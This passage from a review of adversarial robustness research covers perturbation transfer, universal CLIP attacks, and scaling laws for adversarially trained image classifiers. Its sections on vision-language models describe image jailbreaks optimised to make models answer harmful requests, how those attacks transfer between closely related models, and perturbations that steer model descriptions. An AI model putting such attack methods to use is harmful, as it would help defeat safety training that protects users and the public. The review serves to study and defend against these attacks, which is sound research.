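These results make it harder to interpret the visible patterns in attacks on hardened networks, such as those Mummadi and colleagues described. A perturbation made to work on many images can contain recognisable shapes even without adversarial training. Park and colleagues had to magnify their perturbations to show these shapes, whereas perturbations that still work on hardened networks are large enough to see on the photograph itself. Adversarial training clearly increases how large an attack must be, but class-like shapes alone don't show that a network has become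 more like a person.

### Perturbations that people misread

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used ResNet-50 networks to alter photographs of animals. They showed each picture for a fifth of a second and asked 119 people to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

Perturbations built on a standard network hardly affected how people categorized images. Perturbations with an ℓ2 budget of 30, built on a network adversarially trained at a budget of 3, made people abandon the original category about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target category within the same budget did not have this effect. Showing the images for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference, so the errors were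 not just due to haste.

The ℓ2 budget of 30 is ten times the training budget. It would change every colour value by about 20 on the scale of 0 to 255 if spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker limited to changing each value by 8 could reach an ℓ2 length of only about 12. Gaziv and colleagues still call these changes small, because two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 and people still recognise images well under random noise of size 30.

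More robust networks were not always more like people. Relative to their size, perturbations built on a network trained at a budget of 10 disrupted people's answers less than those built on the network trained at 3. Perturbations built on robust networks transferred better to separately trained copies than those built on standard networks. Adversarial training may therefore make the remaining attacks more transferable between similarly trained models, while increasing the budget they need.

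### Errors that people do not share

Gaziv and colleagues' results support the idea that attacks on robust networks change what the picture shows when the perturbation budget is large. Over a wide range of smaller budgets, the networks still make errors that most people don't, since people needed perturbations about twice as strong as a robust network did before they made as many errors. The best CIFAR-10 networks still misclassify far more attacked images than the tenth or so that seem to have lost their original meaning to human viewers. A change in what the picture shows is an even less plausible explanation for the near-total failure of ℓ∞-trained networks under slight warps.

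In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) looked for errors far from any photograph. They started from random noise and followed a network's gradient until the network assigned the image to a chosen class with over 90% confidence, then estimated how many dimensions these images varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 by the same measure.

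If the images that a network classifies as cats fill almost the whole space of possible images, every picture of a dog is close to one of them. As this explanation predicts, across 18 networks, those with fewer dimensions per class had higher robust accuracy. But even the most robust networks assigned vastly more images to a class than people would. Only the classes with the fewest dimensions produced images that began to look right to people.

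Training on far more data did not solve the problem in CLIP. Salvatore and colleagues found images that matched a caption much more closely than real photographs do, and these varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. The figure was just as high for a caption of random letters. This CLIP model had no adversarial training, so the result doesn't conflict with the improvements Croce and colleagues found.

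The dimension counts may overstate the danger for ordinary photographs. The search begins with random noise, which already varies in every dimension, and some of that variation probably remains in the final images. Confident errors on noise also don't prove that a small change to a photograph will fool the model. The correlation with robust accuracy makes the explanation more credible, but robust training could reduce both the dimension counts and the errors without one causing the other.

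The evidence from people is indirect for universal attacks, because Gaziv and colleagues made a separate perturbation for every picture. A universal pattern can be obvious and still leave the object easy to recognise, as a dirty windscreen does. Asking people to name the objects in photographs with universal perturbations built on hardened networks would show how many of the networks' remaining errors people share.

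## Attacks that carry over between vision models

A perturbation that misleads one network can also mislead another with a different architecture and different random starting weights. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the training data causes this. Photographs contain many faint patterns that predict the class well, but a small change to the pixels can reverse them. Networks that learn from similar photographs come to rely on many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them for one network also misleads another.

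Tsipras and colleagues' simplified data has thousands of weak features and works this way by construction. Park and colleagues' relabelling test is better evidence because it used real photographs and showed that perturbations built on one network contain patterns that another can use.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain transfer more generally, without referring to features. Networks trained on similar data with similar losses map inputs to outputs in similar ways, so an input that changes one network's answer tends to change another's.

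Neither account establishes how adversarial training affects whether attacks transfer. An adversarially trained network relies less on fragile patterns, so it should have less in common with a standard network and perhaps more in common with other adversarially trained networks.

### Lightly hardened surrogates

Lightly hardened networks are often better surrogates than standard networks for attacking standard networks, but strongly hardened ones are poor surrogates. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, trained surrogates with a range of adversarial-training budgets and used them to attack networks with standard training. As the budget grew, the attack success rate first rose and then fell.

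They explain this with gradient similarity and smoothness, the two properties that determine the limits on transfer in *TRS*. They measure smoothness with σ, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels), where a small σ means a gently curved loss surface. Their version of the lower limit on transfer rises with both gradient similarity and the surrogate's smoothness.

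Adversarial training makes a network smoother because its loss contains a hidden penalty on curvature. The worst loss within a budget ε is the loss on the original image plus whatever the attack adds:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)=\ell(x)+\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\right]\approx\ell(x)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2$$

The approximation holds if the image is at a local minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero. Doubling the budget then quadruples the weight on curvature.

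Zhang and colleagues found that curvature fell steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off, while gradient similarity to the targets fell gradually throughout. A little adversarial training therefore makes a model much smoother and only slightly less similar to the targets, while more training reduces similarity further and adds almost no smoothness. The table gives success rates against two standard targets for attacks with a budget of 8.

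| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | ImageNette, VGG16 | ImageNette, DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.4% | 93.0% | 28.7% | 42.7% |
| Light adversarial training | 82.7% | 92.2% | 52.1% | 68.7% |
| Strong Mixup | 27.6% | 40.7% | 11.5% | 12.0% |
| Two regularisers, no attacks | 96.6% | 99.9% | 76.6% | 93.6% |

Light hardening helped a lot on ImageNette but did little against attacks on DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10, where it lowered their success rate from 70.7% to 65.3% at an attack budget of only 4.

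The last two rows test the explanation. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, reduced gradient similarity and produced far worse surrogates than standard training. The last row combines two methods that Zhang and colleagues chose because one is good for smoothness and the other for similarity, and it produced the best surrogates of all. These surrogates were trained without attacked images, so robustness training itself can't be what makes a good surrogate.

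Zhang and colleagues suspect that adversarial training reduces similarity because attacked images lie off the manifold of real photographs, so the surrogate learns from slightly different data than the target. Three other ways of altering the training data also lowered both similarity and transfer. This is consistent with their explanation, but each method changes a network in several ways at once. The same trade-off may explain why Shafahi and colleagues' universally trained network, which had only slight robustness to tailored attacks, was a much better surrogate than their PGD-trained one.

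### Attacks between hardened networks

The targets in these comparisons had standard training. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) also tested adversarially trained targets. They trained 36 ImageNet architectures, from a MobileNet with 2.6 million parameters to a vision transformer with 304 million, using a fast variant of adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 2. They took the standard versions from a public collection.

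Testing all 72 networks against one another would have taken too much computation, so the study used four small architectures as surrogates and eight mostly much larger ones as targets, each in a standard and a hardened version. It attacked the same 2,000 photographs on every surrogate, with a budget of 16 and a method designed to transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. The table gives the targets' average accuracy.

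| Target | Unaltered images | Attacks from standard surrogates | Attacks from hardened surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.3% | 32.88% | 26.58% |
| Hardened | 64.3% | 48.09% | 13.16% |

Hardened targets lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy to attacks from standard surrogates, but 51 points to attacks from hardened ones. Awad and colleagues call this a paradox and conclude that hardened networks are especially vulnerable to one another. However, attacks from hardened surrogates lowered the accuracy of standard targets by almost the same amount, 52 points, and the hardened targets ended lower partly because they started 14 points lower. As a share of original accuracy, hardened targets still lost more, about 80% compared with 66%.

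Against standard targets, hardened surrogates had an advantage of only six points on average, and it disappeared when the surrogate and target had similar architectures. Attacks built on a standard DenseNet121 reduced the standard DenseNet201's accuracy to 8.45%, while those built on a hardened DenseNet121 reduced it to 11.95%. EfficientNet-B0 and the larger B7 showed the same pattern. An attacker who knows the target's architecture may do better with a standard surrogate that has a similar architecture.

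Architecture also affected how well attacks transferred between hardened networks. When surrogates and targets were both convolutional, the targets kept 9.0% accuracy. A hardened vision transformer kept 6.9% against attacks from a smaller hardened transformer but 19.3% against attacks from hardened convolutional networks. Larger size offered little protection. Against attacks from hardened surrogates, the hardened EfficientNetV2-L (119 million parameters) kept 14.0% accuracy, and the hardened MobileNetV3-Large (5.5 million) kept 9.3%.

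Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training teaches different networks the same object-level features. In maps of which pixels influenced the answer, an adversarially trained DenseNet121 responded to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the standard version responded to feather texture and patches of background. This agrees with the perceptually aligned gradients of adversarially trained networks, and with Gaziv and colleagues' finding that perturbations built on robust networks transfer better to separately trained copies. But the evidence consists of example pictures. Measuring how similar the gradients of different adversarially trained networks are would test the idea more directly.

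The attack budget of 16 is eight times the training budget of 2, and adversarial training at 2 does not guarantee robustness at 16. White-box PGD with a budget of 5 already reduced all 36 hardened networks to under 13% accuracy. A successful perturbation must therefore exist for almost every image at 16, and the transfer test measures how easily an attacker without the weights can find one.

For attacks within the training budget, Awad and colleagues measured only white-box accuracy. At a budget of 2, PGD reduced the hardened DenseNet201's accuracy from 64.89% to 35.32%. A transferred attack can't do more damage than the best white-box attack of the same size, but it could still do a lot.

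Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are the closest evidence for this case, because they attacked a hardened network at its own training budget of 8. Attacks from a standard surrogate barely lowered its accuracy, while those from a separately hardened copy lowered it by about 23 percentage points. Attacks from hardened surrogates were again more effective, but they reduced accuracy far less than at eight times the budget. These results come from one architecture on small images. Repeating Awad and colleagues' comparison at budgets of 1 and 2 would show whether they hold on ImageNet.

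The warning that widespread hardening would endanger other systems seems overstated. An attacker can already harden a surrogate without help, so publishing a hardened model saves them some computation but doesn't enable a new attack. The harm to the defended model is more troubling. At a perturbation budget of 16, against the stronger kind of surrogate, the lightly hardened targets were less accurate than the undefended ones.

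### One perturbation for many CLIP encoders

An attacker can also improve transfer by using more surrogates. *X-Transfer Attacks* builds universal perturbations with a budget of 12 on pools of up to 64 CLIP encoders, and tests them on nine encoders outside the pools. Averaged over eight datasets, the perturbations removed 48.4% of a model's original accuracy with one surrogate, 69.2% with 16, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64.

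Most of the gain came from the first 16 surrogates. The larger pools also contained bigger and more varied encoders, so the number of surrogates was not the only change. The average includes datasets such as CIFAR-100, where even one surrogate removed 88.3% of accuracy. On ImageNet, attack success rose from 31.2% to 63.4%, and on STL10 from 19.2% to 57.1%.

To save computation, the attack uses only a few encoders at each step, favouring those that the current perturbation fools least. Picking them at random worked nearly as well (66.9% compared with 69.2% for the pool of 16), so the variety of the pool seems to matter more than the selection rule.

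The perturbations outperformed earlier universal attacks on all nine targets, which ranged from a ResNet-50 to ViT-bigG/14, one of the largest CLIP encoders. *X-Transfer Attacks* charts success for each encoder but gives no averages by size, so the evidence about size is indirect and comes from the selection rule. Among the encoders the rule chose most often were versions of ViT-H/14, a very large model trained on huge image collections, and the paper concludes that larger encoders with more training data are generally harder to fool. Architecture also mattered, since perturbations built on ResNets did poorly against transformers, while those built on transformers often worked on ResNets.

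The perturbations also carried over to vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and write text. These models usually contain an image encoder, a language model, and a small network, called a connector, that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. The table shows how much the perturbations lowered each system's scores on captioning pictures and answering questions about them.

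| System | Image encoder | Captions, 1 surrogate | Captions, 64 surrogates | Questions, 1 surrogate | Questions, 64 surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 34.1% | 53.3% | 20.5% | 28.3% |
| LLaVA-7B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 9.4% | 29.6% | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 12.3% | 28.6% | 6.2% | 17.6% |
| BLIP2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 18.9% | 64.1% | 22.7% | 53.7% |

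Systems with the same encoder differ widely. BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 both use the larger ViT-G/14, but they were the most and least affected of the four systems, and BLIP2 lost more than twice as much of its captioning score. OpenFlamingo also lost far more than LLaVA, which has the same encoder. Encoder size therefore predicts little about how vulnerable the whole system is, at least among these four. On a second set of questions, which blind people asked about photos they had taken, the 64-surrogate perturbation removed only 4.0% of MiniGPT-4's score.

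An attacker can also aim a perturbation at a particular description. When the target was a great white shark flying over a bridge, BLIP2 described a city skyline as a shark flying over a city, and the other three systems also mentioned a shark. When the target was a sentence threatening to destroy the user's belongings, LLaVA described a cityscape with a bunch of luggage and bags. The attack was better at adding an object to a description than at making a system repeat a sentence.

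The two adversarially trained CLIP encoders that had largely withstood the ordinary perturbation did worse against ℓ2 perturbations, which removed 58.3% and 27.0% of their accuracy. A universal patch removed about 96% of the accuracy of both, the same as for ordinary encoders. The search kept the ℓ2 perturbations and patches small with a penalty instead of a fixed limit, so these results don't correspond to a specific perturbation budget. They still fit the pattern that adversarial training on small pixel changes doesn't protect against other kinds of alteration.

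All of the surrogates were unhardened. Awad and colleagues' results suggest that unhardened surrogates are less effective against hardened targets, so a pool that included hardened CLIP encoders would be a fairer test.

The appearance of the perturbations offers some support for the idea that transfer comes from shared training data. Most looked like buildings mixed with scraps of text. When the surrogates were encoders fine-tuned on satellite pictures, the perturbations looked like satellite pictures, whichever images the attack used. But the encoders' labels did not match what people see in the perturbations. One encoder labelled many perturbed food photographs as cheese plates and cheesecake, and perturbed scenes as cheese factories.

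### One CLIP surrogate against ordinary classifiers

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used a single ordinary CLIP encoder to attack models that may be unrelated to CLIP. Their attacker knows the names of the target's classes but doesn't have its training data and can't query it while building the attack. A single perturbation must make the target assign most images to a chosen class.

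The tests covered 85 classifiers, with a perturbation budget of 32. Average success was 96.5% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on CIFAR-100. Across seven families of ImageNet classifier it was 69.7%, and the target class, hen, was among the top five predictions 95.5% of the time. These are very high rates for targeted attacks on unseen models, but 32 is a large budget. On CIFAR-10, success fell to 71.1% at a budget of 16. In a small study, ten people who knew the field could see most of the perturbations at 32, but could not see about two thirds of those at 16. They could still name the objects at every perturbation size.

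Transfer success depended heavily on the search method. When Xu and colleagues ran three earlier attacks with the same CLIP surrogate, the attacks' average success rates on ImageNet ranged from 9.4% to 28.2%. When they removed one component of their own method, its success rate fell to 12% or less on every ImageNet architecture in that test. A failure to transfer may therefore reflect a weak attack as easily as a robust target.

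They also perturbed 100 photographs with a budget of 16 and submitted them to each of several commercial services. Baidu's image search returned hens, hen-like objects or related animals for 84% of the photographs, and Google's did so for 53%. The researchers also asked three language models from 2023 and 2024 that accept pictures to say what each photograph showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned the hen in 80% of its counted answers, GPT-4 in 64% and GPT-4o in 54%. These figures include answers that also named the real object. The models named only the hen in 52%, 34% and 16% of answers respectively, and GPT-4o described the hen as an unnatural overlay in a further 24%.

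Adversarial training helped a lot. Thirteen hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers from a public leaderboard assigned between 14.7% and 30.4% of perturbed images to the attacker's chosen class, although the usual attack budget of 32 is four times the 8 typical of adversarial training on this dataset. They classified 56% to 64% of perturbed images correctly, down from 84% to 96% of unaltered ones, so the perturbation also pushed many images into classes the attacker had not chosen.

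Larger networks were not clearly harder to attack in this comparison. Attack success rates ranged from 14.7% to 30.0% against four WideResNet-28-10 networks, depending on their training, and from 24.0% to 29.3% against three much larger networks based on WideResNet-70-16. Training methods and extra data varied along with size, so they could be hiding a real benefit of size. As in *X-Transfer Attacks*, the surrogate was unhardened, and attacks made with a hardened one might have succeeded more often.

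Xu and colleagues also used the diffusion purifier DiffPure to clean images before standard classifiers labelled them. On CIFAR-10, this cut the attack's success rate from 98.5% to 48.8%, but the classifiers then labelled only 40.2% of perturbed images correctly. They hadn't adapted the perturbation to DiffPure, so an attacker who knew about the purifier would probably do better.

### Image jailbreaks that fail to transfer

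The perturbations described so far make a model misread a picture. A more serious attack would use a picture to make a vision-language model answer requests it should refuse, and a single image that did so on commercial models would be easy to share. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) looked for images that work across models, using more than 40 open models, with little success.

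They used gradients to adjust an image's pixels so that each attacked model became more likely to give harmful and useful answers to a set of harmful requests. They varied the image encoder, the language model, the training data, the starting image and the set of requests. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, scored the answers to requests that were not used to adjust the image.

The attack jailbroke every targeted model within 500 steps, whether or not its language model had gone through safety training, and each image worked on many different requests. But an image built on one model had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. Images built on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but did not jailbreak any model outside that group.

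Schaeffer and colleagues then tested nearly identical models. Four shared the same starting weights and differed only in whether their training included one or two additional datasets. An image that scored about 87.5% on the first raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. In another test, an image built on a model after one pass through its training data became less effective as training continued. By the third pass the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack.

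Attacks did not transfer between one pair of nearly identical models. Developers trained the first model's connector and language model together from the start, but trained the second's connector alone before training both. The language models began with the same weights, which suggests that the connector determines whether an attack transfers. When Schaeffer and colleagues jointly attacked eight close relatives of a target, the attack transferred almost perfectly to the target, except when the target was the model trained in two stages.

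They suggest that images give the attacker too much freedom. A 20-token suffix allows roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, while a 512-by-512-pixel image allows about 10^2,000,000. With so many options, the search can find an image that exploits peculiarities of the one or eight models under attack without exploiting anything they share with other models. This would also explain why jailbreaking eight models took no more steps than jailbreaking one.

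None of this resistance comes from adversarial training or size, since every model failed when attacked directly. Developers can't rely on it either, because many companies build products by fine-tuning public models, and an attacker who obtains several models closely related to a product can attack it under the conditions in which transfer worked.

### Attacks on pixels and attacks on representations

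Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues explain the failure by distinguishing data-space attacks, which change the input, from representation-space attacks, which change the numbers inside the network. They argue that only data-space attacks should normally transfer.

Their proof uses two networks that compute the same function in different internal coordinates. The first turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and takes a weighted sum with weights w. The second multiplies the list by the inverse of a matrix Q and adjusts the weights to compensate:

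$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x),\qquad \tilde f(x)=(Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x))=f(x)$$

Changing the input x has exactly the same effect on both networks, so a data-space attack transfers perfectly. Adding a vector δ to the internal representation changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ. These changes are equal only if Q preserves the relevant direction.

If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging vector of its length for the first network, then the effect on the second, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. It is zero on average and has a typical size of

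$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

With 4,096 internal numbers, that is about 1.2%, and half the time it pushes the output in the opposite direction. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't differ by random rotations, so the proof shows only that two networks can agree on every input and still share no internal weakness.

They found the same contrast in ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Universal perturbations added to the pixels worked about as well on the other networks as on the ones they were made to attack. Perturbations added at inner layers usually failed to transfer, with some exceptions at the first layer, where the networks have had the least chance to diverge. The test was small, using 20 images from one class.

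Gupta and colleagues argue that a jailbreak image, although it changes the input, attacks the language model's internal representations rather than its data space, because the language model's native data is text and a picture reaches it only as internal numbers produced by the connector. They found that just after the connector, no two of the vision-language models they compared represented the same pictures similarly. By the last layer, the representations had become similar in models built on the same language model.

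Two further experiments support the view that the connector is what keeps image attacks from transferring. Text suffixes built on two vision-language models transferred to others from the collection Schaeffer and colleagues had used, although success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target. And when Gupta and colleagues altered the connector's output, using only the language model's gradients, the attack transferred. An attacker who can only upload images can't use this second method, because they can't set the connector's output directly.

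The explanation does not easily fit the other results. The perturbations in *X-Transfer Attacks* changed only pixels, yet they misled four vision-language models with different connectors. Xu and colleagues' pixel-only perturbations also misled commercial models. The difference may come from the attacks' aims. Developers train every connector to convey what a picture shows, so a perturbation that makes the encoder represent a shark can work with all of them. A jailbreak has to make the language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and an image built for that purpose can exploit quirks of a single connector. This idea is untested, but running both kinds of attack on the same models, with the same search method and pixel budget, would test it directly.

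A better search could also overturn the negative result. Schaeffer and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They note that another team reported some, using a different set-up. Their caution is reasonable, because in Xu and colleagues' work with CLIP, a new method raised success on ImageNet from at most 28.2% to 69.7% with the same surrogate.

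Greater scale might even help the attacker. Some researchers argue that different models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow. Gupta and colleagues point out that representation-space attacks would then transfer more easily, but they leave the effect of scale for future work. The language models in Schaeffer and colleagues' main comparison had at most 13 billion parameters, so their results provide little evidence about much larger systems.

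## Scaling laws for adversarially trained image classifiers

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will perform from its size, the amount of training data or the computing used for training. The comparisons of large and small networks in the previous sections nearly always changed something besides size, such as the architecture or the data. To fit a scaling law, researchers train many networks with the same recipe, vary only the quantities of interest and measure each network's loss on test images. They then choose a type of formula and find the constants that best match its predictions to the measured losses. A good law also predicts the results of runs left out of the fitting.

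Most of these formulas contain power laws. In a power law, making the network ten times larger divides one part of the loss by the same factor, whatever the network's starting size.

### A loss formula for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they made more with diffusion models and similar generators. Each run used 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, nearly all of them used only once. The images came in seven grades of quality, with Fréchet Inception Distances (FID) from 35.54 for the worst to 1.65 for the best, where 0 would mean a perfect match to real images. Every run used TRADES adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 8.

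They tried three formulas, and this one produced their main predictions:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss that comes from having too small a network, and the second is the loss from having too few images. E' is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. The quality of the images affects the last two terms:

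$$E'=E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16},\qquad B'=B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}$$

Poor images raise the floor E'. They also lower B', because a trainer gains less from having more of them.

The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Halving the first term therefore takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Because the two exponents are almost equal, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate.

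Following that advice, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of only 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best ordinary WideResNet had reached 70.69% with 267 million parameters and the same amount of computing, and the record at the time, held by a modified WideResNet, was 71.07%. Their largest network, with 366 million parameters, was trained on 500 million images (some repeated) and reached 73.71%. The formula gives about 73% for a run of that size, so it remained accurate slightly beyond the range of the runs used to fit it.

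### The predicted ceiling

To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

The table applies the formula and this line to the record network and to hypothetical improvements on it. The accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack, and are usually about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

| Parameters | Training images | Image quality | Predicted accuracy |
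|---|---|---|---|
| 366 million | 500 million | Best available | 74% |
| Unlimited | 500 million | Best available | 78% |
| 366 million | Unlimited | Best available | 79% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Best available | 84% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Perfect | 90% |

Enlarging the network alone would therefore add only about four points, however large it became. The often-quoted ceiling of 90% also depends on synthetic images of perfect quality, which no generator yet produces.

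Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with perfect training images, reaching human accuracy at sorting tiny pictures into ten classes would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Their record run used a little over 10²¹ operations. By the formula, the best use of 10³⁰ operations would be to train a network with a few trillion parameters on tens of trillions of images.

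Adversarial training takes more compute than standard training partly because it builds attacks at every step. A standard training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes. Ten PGD steps add about twenty more, and TRADES also processes both the altered and the unaltered image, bringing the total to about 27, or nine times the compute of a standard step.

### People tested on the attacked images

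A ceiling below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula, or it could mean that some attacked images have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 of the 10,000 test images that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of their research group and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

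On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers then counted an image as valid, meaning that it still fitted its label, if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly or if one did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had added features of another class. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

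About 7% of the test images fooled the network but were invalid because they no longer matched their labels, so these failures are flaws in the test. Another 19% fooled the network even though people could still recognize them. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

At a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10, an attacker can change what some pictures show, so no classifier can be right on every attacked image. Removing every error would require a smaller budget or the exclusion of these invalid images. But nearly three quarters of the record network's failures were on valid images.

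The study was small, and its participants worked on the project. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered images, so some of the confusion comes from pictures that are only 32 pixels wide. But the attacks were aimed at the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that an attack aimed at people might have fooled the participants more often.

The match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. If only the 727 invalid images are impossible to classify correctly, the limit is nearer 93%. Bartoldson and colleagues' third formula, which treats data quality differently, predicts a ceiling of about 87%. There is probably a limit around 90%, but we can't conclude that two independent methods have measured it to within a point.

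Invalid images may also harm training. In one example, the ten-step training attack altered an image of a horse so that it could pass for a horse or a dog, but the network was still trained to label it a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing such images from training too, but they did not test this.

### More computing on the same images

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a gloomier result on the same dataset and budget. They trained 320 WideResNets with 36 million to 266 million parameters, and varied the loss function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the data included a million synthetic images. They then took the best network at each level of computing and fitted a simple power law:

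$$\text{accuracy}=C\times(\text{operations})^{0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, using ten times as much compute raises accuracy by about 2.3% of its value, for example from 60% to 61.4%. With enough compute, the formula would give an accuracy above 100%, so it can only describe the range tested.

Their best network reached 60.14% accuracy. When they copied a published recipe with a reported accuracy of 63.58%, they got 59.92%, and careful checking did not explain the difference. By their scaling law, using a hundred times more compute would add less than three points, so some unknown detail of training mattered more than that increase would.

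The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than about a million distinct images, so they used extra computing for larger networks, stronger training attacks and more passes over the same images. In Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, none of these can remove the loss caused by having too few images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports much the same for networks with mathematically certified robustness. Longer training on a fixed dataset soon stopped helping, while more data helped until the network was too small to benefit.

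### Larger networks and web-scale data on ImageNet

*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) found that adversarial training on ImageNet benefits more from depth than standard training does. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised accuracy under attack by 2.4 percentage points, while the same change in standard training raised ordinary accuracy by only 0.5. Robustness was still improving at 638 layers. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks usually considered deep are too shallow for adversarial training, because attacked images are harder to fit than ordinary ones.

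A training detail again affected robustness much more than network size did. Xie and Yuille's 152-layer network had 20.9% accuracy under attack when trained on a mixture of attacked and unaltered images, and 39.2% when trained on attacked images alone. They traced the difference to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages over each batch. Attacked and unaltered images have different averages, so a mixture gives poor estimates for both. Keeping separate averages for each kind recovered almost all the lost robustness.

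Five years later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained vision transformers with up to a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images. To save compute, they trained mostly on shrunken images with weak attacks of one or two steps, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet under attacks with a budget of 4, for networks of increasing size from ViT-B to ViT-L to ViT-H.

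| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Training | Unaltered | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | Short | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | None | Short | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | None | Short | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | 13 million images | Short | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | 13 million images | Longer | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | 13 million images | Longer | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | 400 million images | Much longer | 80.5% | 62.2% |
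| ViT-H | 1.3 billion images | Longest | 83.3% | 68.2% |

When trained only on ImageNet, ViT-H was barely more accurate under attack than ViT-L, although it used more than three times the compute. With 13 million more training images, its advantage grew to 2.2 points. This fits Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that model size and data should grow together.

The billion-parameter network reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the previous best, and used about 12 times as much computing. That gain is far larger than Debenedetti and colleagues' law would suggest. Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the gains were levelling off, but they did not fit a curve, and the last steps in the table change size, data and training length at once.

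Wang and colleagues' network also withstood some attacks it had not trained on. Its accuracy was 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the pixel changes. Both figures were about 13 or 14 points higher than for earlier networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Broader training data may therefore help against unseen attacks, although more pictures of the same ten CIFAR-10 classes did not. But these attacks still make only small changes to pixels, and Wang and colleagues did not test warps.

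*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a much steeper benefit from size across a range of vision models. According to its fitted line, attack success falls by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Attack success here is an average over random noise, shapes and objects placed over the picture, and standard sets of corrupted or redrawn images. None of these involves a search for the model's weak points, so the result is only weak evidence of how size affects resistance to PGD.

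### Where the records stand

In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' network still ranked first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy was 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' original network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first.

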